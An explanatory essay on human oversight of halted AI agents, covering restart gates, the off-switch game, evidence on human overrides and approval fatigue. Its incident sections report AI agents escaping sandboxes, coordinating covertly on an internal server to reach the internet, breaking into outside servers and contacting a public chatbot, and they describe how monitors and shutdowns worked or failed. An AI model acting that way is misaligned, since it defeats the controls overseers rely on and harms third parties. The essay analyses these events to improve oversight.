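The engineers may not find every cause before the payments are due. For each remaining unknown, the most important question is probably whether the planned limits would still work if the answer turned out to be bad. The sample request in the previous section lists one unknown, whether other suppliers' invoices contain similar hidden instructions. The agent could still be restarted, because the limits in that request would prevent it from asking for passwords or paying anyone new, so a second hidden instruction could do little harm. But if the engineers don't know whether an intruder reached the server that enforces those limits, the agent should stay halted, because the limits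 may not hold.

### A restart that failed within days

Something similar to Salem happened at OpenAI in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was training new research models in May and June, and many of their agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. The agents discovered that they could leave notes for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages, and agents used these notes to share ways of reaching the internet.

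On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the server and caused an outage. The security team blocked one route that agents had used to gain extra privileges, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server. Tests of the models' hacking abilities then resumed. By 8 July agents had regained internet access and built a new message board. On 11 July they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

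The team had repaired the damage without knowing what the agents had been doing. In late May, an internal OpenAI team had seen an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access, but the leaders handling the July outage didn't know about the board or its significance. The rebuild also wiped the board, which was evidence of how the agents worked together. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

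The restarted tests also included the tasks that the agents had the most reason to cheat on. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and some of those 198 may have had no solution. During the Hugging Face incident, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this group. Investigators calculated that figure only afterwards, so the staff who restarted the tests could not have used it, but they could have asked what the agents were doing when the server failed.

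The monitors that read the models' reasoning were not running on these tests either. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging but weaker evidence than it sounds, because OpenAI had used the incident to improve its monitors' ability to catch this kind of behaviour. An incident in September provides a fairer test because nobody had used it to improve the monitor.

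### Bringing work back in stages

OpenAI was much more careful after it discovered the break-in. It paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code and then considered each workload separately. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models it meant to release.

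On 18 August, OpenAI reported that many workloads were still waiting to move to more secure environments. Its largest planned training run was on hold while smaller runs tested the models' behaviour and the new safeguards. This kind of limited restart is useful because each small run produces evidence about whether the next can go ahead. It works best if the danger grows gradually with the size of the run. If a dangerous behaviour appears only in the largest run, the smaller ones will make that run look safer than it is.

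The company gave priority to moving safety and alignment work, which makes sense because the other restarts depend on what that work finds. But a workload's purpose is not evidence that it is safe. The tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in were meant to help OpenAI choose safeguards, and they ran with fewer protections than its public products. When the company later ran the same kind of test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, the tendency to compromise infrastructure in some cases fell more than a hundredfold.

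In another 2026 case, recounted by Enterprise DNA, OpenAI paused deployment of a model built for long tasks. The company had told the model to post its results to Slack, but it found a weakness in its sandbox in under an hour and instead posted a proposed change to a public software project. OpenAI closed the proposal and made new tests from the failure. It apparently brought the model back with a monitor that halts a suspicious session until the user resumes it.

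That would make each user the steward of their own session. The user knows what the task is for and may recognise a strange step at once. But users want their tasks finished, and they can't see anyone else's session. A user looking at one agent on OpenAI's message board might have seen only a harmless request for a missing file, which was how the board began.

### Thirty minutes to show that an alarm is false

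After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI introduced a 30-minute rule for its most severe alerts. The rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want an activity to continue, so uncertainty leads to a halt. The 30 minutes begin when the alert reaches staff, and OpenAI aims to issue the alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The monitoring takes a lot of computing, roughly a fifth as much as the activity being monitored.

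Fortune (2026) describes the pause as automatic, but in the company's own account, staff decide whether to pause. Fortune also reports that Anthropic has built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person, who can examine the task afterwards.

On 20 September a real incident tested OpenAI's arrangements. (Some news agency copies, including NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, give the date as 2 September.) According to the company's report, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in training had to identify a person from clues about a blog post, using only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it tested its network access, found a gap in the restrictions and sent a test question to a public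 chatbot. When that worked, it sent 18 more.

The monitoring worked well. It raised an alert within 15 minutes of the breach, and human reviewers took it up three minutes later, according to *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* by the Chinese state broadcaster's correspondent 吴 (2026). Staff stopped the run about two hours and 48 minutes after the breach. If the thirty-minute rule applied to this alert, they should have paused it after about 45 minutes.

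Business Standard quotes OpenAI's explanation that the run should have stopped automatically but didn't, which left people unsure whether to stop it. An automatic stop can cause such confusion because a reviewer who opens an alert and finds the run still going might reasonably assume the software had classified the activity as harmless.

Salem's operators had also hesitated, checking the state of the plant before they trusted the alarm. The NRC had the company rewrite its procedure so that when the panel showed a trip signal from the protection system, operators had to stop the reactor by hand at once and investigate afterwards. A similar rule for AI would require whoever acknowledges a top-level alert to stop the run immediately if it is still going. The dashboard would help by showing "stop ordered" separately from "stop confirmed", so that a run that continues after the order looks like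 a fault.

### The case for resuming in October

OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Its safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to run, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. The agent had shown that this assumption was false. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient.

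The company announced that before restarting, it would confirm that it had closed the gap and have testers attack the system further. It also made the cautious decision never to resume training the model involved. That training had correctly penalised this behaviour but hadn't prevented it, so more of the same training would have been a weak reason to trust the model.

Training resumed on 1 October, eleven days after the incident. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* sets out the company's case. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found and used previously unknown flaws in outside software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services to leave sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. The company fixed these problems, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring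 and shutdown systems. It also barred internet access during the training of its most advanced models.

OpenAI reported finding no way onto the internet that was both easy for agents to use and hidden from its monitors. Routes that are difficult to exploit could still exist, as could easy ones that the monitors would detect. The easy ones are tolerable only if someone stops the agent quickly after an alert, which hadn't happened on 20 September. The case for resuming therefore depended heavily on the improved shutdown system. A convincing test of that system would have been to trigger alerts in real runs without warning and time how long each run took to stop.

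Finding and fixing flaws also doesn't show how many are left. Biologists face a similar problem when they count fish in a lake, and their method would give a rough estimate. Suppose two teams search separately, one finding 12 flaws and the other 10, with 6 flaws on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about half of all the flaws. The estimated total is then

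*N* = (12 × 10) / 6 = 20

The teams have found 16 different flaws between them, so about four remain. The real number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones. Still, if two teams found a dozen flaws each and had almost none in common, it would be far too early to restart.

The October restart was much better supported than the July one. OpenAI knew how the agent had escaped, had tested its repairs by attacking them, and restarted with tighter limits. The weakest part was independent review. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and another outside evaluator, Redwood Research, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year but had not verified the company's fixes.

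### Who could have refused

In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and one other model under a US government order. The company could not restore full access while the order's restrictions remained, so restarting Fable 5 in effect required decisions by both the company and the government. The filter that Anthropic trained before the model's return was a narrow repair. It was good evidence about the bypass that had caused the halt, but much weaker evidence about other ways around the model's safeguards.

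| Case | Who stopped the system | Who approved the restart | Main evidence | Could an outsider refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salem, 22 February 1983 | Operators, by hand | Plant staff | The reactor seemed to have shut down normally | Not in practice, because nobody had noticed the failure |
| Salem, 25 February 1983 | Operators, by hand | The owner, with the NRC's agreement | Probable cause, new parts, repeated tests, retrained operators | Yes, the NRC |
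| OpenAI's hacking tests, early July 2026 | An outage caused by the agents | OpenAI | A rebuilt server and removed credentials | No sign of it |
| OpenAI's long-task model, 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI for the model; apparently users for halted sessions | New tests based on the failure | No sign of it |
| OpenAI's research workloads, from late July 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI, one workload at a time | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring | No sign of it |
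| OpenAI's most capable models, September 2026 | OpenAI staff, by hand, after the automatic stop failed | OpenAI | A closed gap, simulated attacks and repairs | No sign of it |
| Anthropic's Fable 5, June 2026 | Anthropic, under a government order | Anthropic and the US government | A filter against the known bypass | Yes, the US government |

There are fair reasons to leave these decisions to the company. Its engineers understand the systems best, and an outsider might need weeks to learn enough to judge a repair. OpenAI also says its pauses caused great cost and delay, and some of the delayed work was safety research. But a company that bears the cost of every extra day has a reason to find its own evidence sufficient, and OpenAI also decided what evidence to collect.

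The response plan that OpenAI is revising will include clearer rules on who can stop a run or approve restarting it. OpenAI does not identify those people or say whether any of them will come from outside the company.

Evaluators who work inside the laboratories, such as METR's team at Anthropic, don't appear to hold a veto either. METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident independently and published their report on the same day as OpenAI's. Reports like these can't delay the current restart, though they can make a company more careful about the next one.

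OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had resumed more than three weeks earlier. On 29 October lawmakers called for independent oversight to come before a restart. Training had by then been running for four weeks, so the call could only affect a later restart or lead to another pause. An outside reviewer has no real power to refuse a restart unless they hear about it before it happens.

Under an NRC procedure, a senior official responds to some serious shutdowns by setting up an oversight panel and considering whether to send the plant an order or letter listing what it must do to get approval to restart. In 1989 GAO's *NRC's Restart Actions Appear Reasonable But Criteria Needed*, a review by Congress's auditors, found that the NRC had no set criteria for what should follow a shutdown, although at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania it had approved a plan of repairs, carried out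 several inspections and held public meetings. In September OpenAI also announced its conditions for restarting in advance, but it judged for itself whether it had met them.

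## When a person can improve on the machine's judgement

Letting someone refuse a restart helps only if their refusals are right often enough to justify the delay. In the best field evidence, most people who overrule a good algorithm do worse than it would have done alone. But a minority do better, and an objection can be worth acting on even when it is probably mistaken.

### What a steward needs

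In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They say a person needs four things to do that: the power to change what the system does or causes (causal power), enough knowledge of the situation (epistemic access), command of their own decisions and attention (self-control), and a wish to do the job properly (fitting intentions).

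A steward has causal power if a refusal keeps the agent halted. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to make a difference, such as a broken stop button. A refusal would be a pseudo-option if the engineer could restart the agent from another console. People often lack causal power over AI systems. Perez had two language models classify reports of harm from AI and found no stop in about 80% of 1,213 incidents. In cases involving AI agents where a stop was possible but absent, people usually lacked the technical means to stop the agent, not the legal authority.

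For epistemic access, the steward of the payments agent needs to know only what the agent requested, whether the cause of the halt has gone, and what will happen to the suppliers if the steward refuses. Self-control can fail even when all of this information is on the screen, because a steward woken at three in the morning after a long shift may be unable to concentrate on it.

The finance director from the opening example would probably fail on intentions, because the job rewards getting the payments out. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict in a hiring manager who must both pick the best candidates and check the selection software for unfairness.

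They also argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for the outcome. So if a steward lacked any of these, the company can't fairly blame them for a bad restart, even though they signed off on it.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) considers the whole arrangement of people and machines, and proposes two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing. Tracking means that the system responds to the human reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. One of the paper's examples is a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did well, but it was detecting the snow that appeared behind most of the wolves, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

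A restart gate makes the same kind of mistake if it checks only that the system matches an approved copy, because the approved copy may be what caused the alarm. If the gate would still open while the reason for the halt remained, either a person has to judge whether that reason is still present or engineers have to add a check for it.

Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects. That person need not be the one at the controls. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss aircraft with collision-avoidance systems, which pilots normally obey in a split-second emergency but can override. A pilot who failed to check the aircraft beforehand may be responsible for a later collision. If the designers made such a check impossible, they are responsible instead. A steward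 should likewise find out before taking the job whether a refusal keeps the agent halted, and the people who build the gate should make that easy to test.

### Enough time to decide

A person can meet all these conditions and still be too late. For an intervention to prevent harm,

time to detect + time to understand + time to act < time until the harm

Suppose the payments agent can send a fraudulent transfer four seconds after it starts. A monitor might detect the attempt in one second and revoke the agent's credentials in another. A person who needs two minutes to read the alert can't prevent that transfer, however good their judgement.

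*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that testing beforehand can't cover every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take, and that reviewing its outputs afterwards doesn't reliably catch its errors. It concludes that people must judge the agent's work while it is running, when they have the least time.

A halt changes this, because the time limit then depends on the harm the halt causes. For the payments agent, a person has six hours to decide instead of four seconds, and a required stop after ten payments gives them more time once the agent is running again.

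Each part of the sum needs its own measurement, because speeding up one part won't help if another is slow. In OpenAI's September incident, for example, reviewers had the alert within about 18 minutes but took much longer to stop the run.

### When the person and the machine disagree

Suppose an automated check correctly judges whether a restart is safe 95% of the time, and a steward does so 85% of the time. Each is as accurate on safe restarts as on unsafe ones, their errors are independent, and half of all proposed restarts are unsafe. If the check passes a restart and the steward objects, how likely is the steward to be right?

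Out of 4,000 proposed restarts, 2,000 are unsafe, and the check wrongly passes 100 of those. The steward objects to 85 of them. The check also correctly passes 1,900 safe restarts, and the steward wrongly objects to 285. So the steward makes 370 objections to restarts that the check has passed, and 85 of them are right:

85 / (85 + 285) = 23%

The steward's objections can be worth acting on even though most of them are wrong. Acting on all 370 prevents 85 bad restarts but causes 285 needless halts. That is worthwhile if a bad restart does more than about 3.4 times (285 / 85) as much harm as a needless halt, which is probably true for an agent that can send money to thieves.

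When the check refuses a restart that the steward thinks is safe, the numbers are the same with the roles reversed, so the steward is again right 23% of the time. Overruling the check in these cases would cause 285 bad restarts and avoid 85 needless halts. That would be worthwhile only if a needless halt were more than 3.4 times as harmful as a bad restart.

The table compares four rules over the same 4,000 cases, with a bad restart weighted ten times as heavily as a needless halt.

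| Rule | Bad restarts | Needless halts | Total cost, in needless halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The check decides alone | 100 | 100 | 1,100 |
| The steward can refuse what the check passes | 15 | 385 | 535 |
| The steward can overrule the check either way | 300 | 300 | 3,300 |
| The steward can permit what the check refuses | 385 | 15 | 3,865 |

If a steward can overrule the check in both directions and does so at every disagreement, the check has no effect on the decision. The company then gets the steward's 85% accuracy instead of the check's higher accuracy. A steward who only has a veto can add caution but can't remove any. This is why the two-key rule lets people stop a system on their own judgement but not start it alone.

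The result depends on the assumptions, especially on how common unsafe restarts are. If only one in ten restarts is unsafe, an objection to a restart that the check has passed is right 3% of the time, and acting on it is justified only if a bad restart does about 30 times as much harm as a needless halt. At the same rate, the steward is right 73% of the time when overruling a refusal. The case against overruling is then weaker, though it would still do more harm than good on average if a bad restart were more than 2.7 times as harmful as a needless halt.

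A strict gate will sometimes keep an agent halted even though a steward correctly insists that it is safe. The steward should be able to respond, for example by ordering a new measurement or having engineers repair a faulty check. These remedies are slower than an override, but they don't require anyone to trust the steward's opinion over the evidence.

### The Off-Switch Game

The calculation so far treats the machine as a fixed check. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) consider a machine that can choose whether to let a person overrule it. It can act without asking the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the machine off. The machine aims to do what is best for the person but is unsure what that is.

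Suppose an agent is considering an unusual batch of payments. It estimates an 80% chance that sending them would be worth 10 to the company and a 20% chance that it would cost 20. Sending them at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, and switching off is worth nothing. If the agent waits for a steward who always decides correctly, the batch goes out only if it is good, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. The agent does better by waiting because it learns from the steward's decision whether the batch is good.

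Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that a machine never loses by waiting for the decision of a person who always chooses correctly. The machine strictly gains whenever it assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, even if it rates good as fairly likely.

Human error weakens the result. If the steward decides wrongly with probability *e*, waiting is worth

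8(1 − *e*) − 4*e* = 8 − 12*e*

This is more than 4 only if *e* is below one in three, so a steward who is wrong 15% of the time would still be worth waiting for. But suppose the agent is 98% sure that the batch is good. Sending it at once is then worth 9.4 and waiting is worth 9.8 − 10.2*e*, so waiting is better only if the steward is wrong less than about 4% of the time. If the steward is wrong 15% of the time, the agent would, by its own estimate, serve the company better by bypassing the switch.

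Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows quite well what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch. When the machine's uncertainty follows a normal distribution, their formula for the gain from waiting is

Δ = σ² E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| Pr(*C*)

Here *U* is the true value of the action, and μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the machine's belief about it. π(*U*) is the probability that the person allows an action of value *U*, and π′ is the rate at which that probability rises with *U*. *C* is the event that the person reverses the machine's best guess. The first term is large when the machine is unsure and the person's decision depends strongly on *U*. The second term is the loss the reversals would cause if they were random and unrelated to *U*.

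Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a machine much less certain than its evidence warrants makes poor choices and becomes less useful, which is a reason not to make machines as unsure as possible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same need to balance a machine's uncertainty with its usefulness. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) criticise an earlier version of the game for modelling an irrational person as someone who chooses whatever is worst. They instead model a person who struggles to tell similar options apart, and have the machine learn that person's tastes from examples, such as which of two amounts of butter makes a better risotto. They still find that the machine must be uncertain about the person's preferences to leave the switch alone.

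The original game assumes that the person knows everything the machine knows. Stewards usually don't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption. In their main example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the deletion program is of the older or newer type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the program has these values:

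| | Older program | Newer program |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person has to decide without knowing which program the assistant has. Their best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. They do better if the assistant runs the older program without asking and waits only with the newer one. This arrangement is worth 1.75, even though the assistant sometimes bypasses a perfectly rational person.

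The assistant could fix this by telling the person which program it has. The person could then avoid both bad combinations, which raises the average to 2, and the assistant could always wait. Garber and colleagues prove that such full reports make it safe to leave the decision to the person, but partial measures are less dependable. In some of their examples, telling the person more, or letting the two exchange a limited message, gives the assistant reason to wait less often.

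All these models assume that the machine wants what is best for the person. A halted agent may not, so a restart gate keeps the credentials out of its reach instead of relying on its willingness to wait. The models still show that a steward's decision is valuable to the extent that it depends on facts or preferences the machine lacks. A steward who guesses adds nothing, and one who has less information than the machine may make things worse.

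### Judges and managers who overrule an algorithm

A bail decision is rather like a decision to restart a halted AI system. The authorities are holding someone, an algorithm recommends release or detention, and a judge makes the final decision. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 such cases, decided by 62 judges in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. The algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again before trial. Judges overruled 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

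Comparing outcomes directly would be misleading for two reasons. First, a strict judge will have fewer released defendants who misbehave just because fewer go free, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm set to release the same share of defendants. Second, nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the court assigned judges to cases almost at random, and some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score. The outcomes in those judges' cases made it possible to estimate how defendants whom other judges detained would have behaved.

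The judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ten per cent of the judges did better than the algorithm and 90% did worse. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had overruled it at random.

The better judges overruled the algorithm about as often as the weaker ones, and for defendants who looked similar in the data it used. The two groups seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges reported giving more weight to mental health, drug problems and money. The weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. They also overreacted to vivid events. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they became more likely to detain low-risk defendants in other cases.

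*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) found a similar pattern at 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. People hired with the test stayed about 15% longer. Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who overruled the test more often made worse hires on average. If they had good private information, their hires should have been better. However, staying in a job is only one sign of a good hire, and some managers may have been looking for something else.

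Stewards might do better than these judges and managers. The algorithms learned from thousands of similar cases, while every serious halt of an AI agent may be different. The judges also generally had less than five minutes per hearing. But a steward who has just read about another company's disaster might refuse a harmless restart for the same reason that the judges detained harmless people.

Private information can make even a poor general judge useful. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) lists context, preferences and expertise among the things people can contribute to an agent's work. Suppose a steward objects only when they know something specific, such as that a supplier phoned yesterday to report that its email had been hacked. Suppose they therefore object to only 20% of the unsafe restarts that the check has passed and 1% of the safe ones. In the earlier example,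 this steward would make 20 correct objections and 19 mistaken ones. They would miss most of the unsafe restarts, but about half of their objections would be right, compared with 23% for the steward who judges every case on general impressions.

It makes sense, then, to ask a steward who objects what they know that the check doesn't cover. A specific fact should count for much more than a vague worry, though a vague worry can still justify a short delay to investigate.

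A company might also want to find out which of its stewards resemble the best judges. The court averaged about 600 cases per judge. A company with ten serious halts a year would need sixty years to reach that number, so it would have to use practice cases.

### People supervising AI agents

Two experiments from 2026 tested people in a position closer to a steward's. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

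One group had to approve every action and approved 40% of the seven kinds of overreach. This includes a less alarming case, a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which most people allowed. Without that call, the figure is 32%. For a second group, an AI model reviewed the actions first and sent the participants ten to decide on. These were all seven cases of overreach and three actions the task required. The participants approved 46% of the overreach.

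A third group wrote general rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They mostly chose "ask", and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. This group's results are harder to compare with the others' because Yan assigned later recruits to it without randomising. All three groups reported a high sense of control. The experiment used no real money or messages, so people may have been more careless than they would be at work, but their sense of control was still a poor guide to how well they were protected.

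*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested people with some knowledge of the task by having 36 programmers use an AI agent to write short pieces of code. Some of the agent's code was correct, some had a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and some had a fault that the checks did not detect. The instructions warned all the programmers that the checks covered only basic functions.

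The programmers fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they missed the fault, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they found the fault and 5.8 minutes on the others. Those who found faults also spent a larger share of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. A gate that measured a steward's attention by counting clicks would not record that time.

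People were more alert just after something had visibly gone wrong. They fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came directly after a task with a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small and the tasks differed in difficulty. If the effect is real, people are likely to be more alert when making the first decision after a halt, because the alarm has just shown that something may be wrong, than when they later decide whether to lift the agent's limits after a run of successful payments.

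### Automation bias and loss of skill

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for other evidence. Sterz and colleagues point out that it is reasonable to turn to other work when a system is nearly always right, so the bias needn't come from laziness. But the habit continues when the system is wrong. A restart gate encourages automation bias because the steward usually receives the request after the machine-side check has passed, and is then in the same position as the programmers whose code had passed its checks.

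The earlier calculation assumed that a steward catches 85% of the unsafe restarts that the check misses. If the check's approval made stewards as inattentive as those programmers, they might catch only 39%. Of the 100 unsafe restarts that the check passed, 61 would then go ahead instead of 15.

One remedy, which Sterz and colleagues discuss for AI advice in general, is to have people make up their own minds before they see the machine's answer. Each steward could record a provisional decision, with reasons, before the gate shows the result of the state check. People tend to dislike this kind of procedure, and it takes longer, but it is probably practical for a company that restarts an agent a few times a year. It would be much harder to justify for someone answering dozens of prompts a day.

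The paperwork can also push stewards towards agreeing with the machine. Sterz and colleagues suggest that stewards who have to write a report only when they overrule the machine may let a doubtful output stand because they can't fully explain their doubt. The gate should require reasons whether stewards accept the output or overrule it.

Automation may also weaken the skill the steward needs. Dissanayake and colleagues trace this worry to Lisanne Bainbridge's "ironies of automation". When a machine takes over routine work, people must still step in when it fails, but they get less of the practice that would prepare them to do so. One interviewee felt that their coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI wrote all their code.

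That is an impression, and the experiment did not follow anyone for long enough to measure a decline. It did find that skill mattered. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent faults, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%, although the top group had only seven people and the bottom group six. Experience of using AI agents made no detectable difference. So a steward who used to prepare supplier payments by hand may be better at spotting a strange one than a colleague who has only managed the agent, but that advantage could fade without practice.

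Practice cases would help with several of these problems. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that people recognise a system's errors better after training that exposes them to some. Each month, a company could give its stewards old restart requests, a few with planted faults, and record who finds the faults. The stewards would keep their skills, and the company would learn whose objections to take most seriously.

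### What average accuracy leaves out

A defender of human override could accept all this evidence and still object that average accuracy is the wrong test, because a steward might also be there to prevent a rare catastrophe or to be accountable for the decision.

In the main example, a steward's veto caused 285 needless halts. It would still be worth having if it also prevented one disaster that would have done more harm than all those halts. Machines can fail badly in situations that their designers didn't foresee. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven recount that during the Falklands War a British naval defence system classified an incoming Exocet missile as friendly because allies used that type. Anyone who knew that Argentina had fired it would have recognised the danger.

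But people don't automatically judge better when more is at stake. Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they repeated their analysis counting only new violent crimes, and again with a measure that reflected the social cost of different kinds of misconduct. This doesn't settle the matter for unprecedented failures, because an algorithm can learn about violent crime from past cases but has no past cases of a failure that has never happened before. Such failures are also too rare for anyone to measure how well people prevent them. The best argument for a human veto in these cases is that people can draw on knowledge from outside the system, which is reasonable but has little direct evidence behind it.

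Accountability is a separate reason to require human authorisation. Suppliers who lose money deserve an explanation from someone who had the authority to prevent the loss, and a person can give reasons, apologise and lose their job. But a signature doesn't create accountability if the signer had no real choice. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Compared with participants who had a meaningful choice, those without one felt they had known less and saw a weaker connection between their actions and the crash.

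A machine's recommendation can also protect the decision-maker from blame. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail decisions that judges made with and without an algorithm's recommendation. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common. Albright attributes this to judges expecting less blame for a mistake if the algorithm recommended it. A steward whose screen shows that every check has passed is in much the same position, because approving is easier to defend afterwards than refusing.

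The company can correct for this in how it treats refusals. If the figures in the main example are roughly right, about three in four objections to restarts that passed the check will prove needless, even when acting on all of them is sensible. A manager who reviews them one at a time will see a steward who is usually wrong and keeps delaying the payments. If the company judges its stewards that way, they will soon learn to approve everything. It should instead ask whether the steward had a good reason at the time, and whether the delay was small compared with the loss it might have prevented.

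## Approval fatigue

Stewards can come to approve everything even if nobody criticises them for refusing. After two hundred harmless requests, the next one is unlikely to get the attention the first one did. This decline is usually called approval fatigue. At least three things can cause it, though the name suggests only tiredness, and a remedy for one cause may do little about the others.

*Habituation* is the weakening of a person's response to something repeated. People soon stop noticing a prompt that always looks the same, even when they are well rested. The *low-prevalence effect* is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare, and it depends on what people expect to find. *Workload* matters because someone with 200 requests to answer in a day has little time for each and is tired by the end.

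Changing the prompt's layout might reduce habituation, and hiring a second reviewer would halve each reviewer's workload, but harmful requests would still be the same tiny proportion of what each reviewer sees.

### Why people miss rare dangers

The classic study is *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005). People missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, but 30% when only one display in a hundred did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. People can miss even more when targets are rarer still. In a luggage-screening game, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

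People can apparently still tell targets from harmless objects about as well as before, but they want more evidence before they report one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe this as a consistent finding, and radiologists and airport screeners show much the same pattern as novices. To some extent the change is sensible. A person should report a target if what they see is at least *L* times as likely with a target present as without one, where

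*L* = ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

and *p* is the share of cases that contain a target. If both mistakes cost the same, *L* is 1 when half the cases contain a target and 99 when one in a hundred does. But if a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, *L* is only about 0.1 for the rarer target, so a faint suspicion is enough. People who grow more reluctant as targets get rarer are responding to the first part of the formula. They go wrong when they neglect the second.

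It isn't settled why people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering.

### Warnings in browsers and hospitals

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded how people responded to more than 25 million web browser warnings. Chrome users clicked through 70% of warnings about faulty security certificates, while Firefox users clicked through a third. Users of both browsers clicked through no more than about a quarter of malware and phishing warnings. So people hadn't stopped reading warnings altogether, and a warning's design and subject made a large difference. But habituation can set in quickly. A 2015 brain-imaging study by Anderson and colleagues found that activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw the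 same warning, and dropped less if its appearance kept changing.

Hospitals have a longer record of approval fatigue. Their prescribing software warns doctors when two medicines may interact, and doctors override most of the warnings. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts. Other studies over twenty years found override rates between 58% and 96%.

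Many of these overridden alerts were not worth acting on. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covered primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. Its reviewers picked the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often and examined eight overrides by each. They judged 68% of these overrides appropriate. The other 32% (158 overrides) increased patients' risk of harm, including damage to the heart.

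A high approval rate for AI requests means little unless one also knows how many requests deserved a refusal. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them, and a reviewer who approves everything unread approves 100%. Someone who refuses 7% of requests at random has an approval rate of 93% but catches, on average, only 7% of the harmful ones.

### Claude Code's permission prompts

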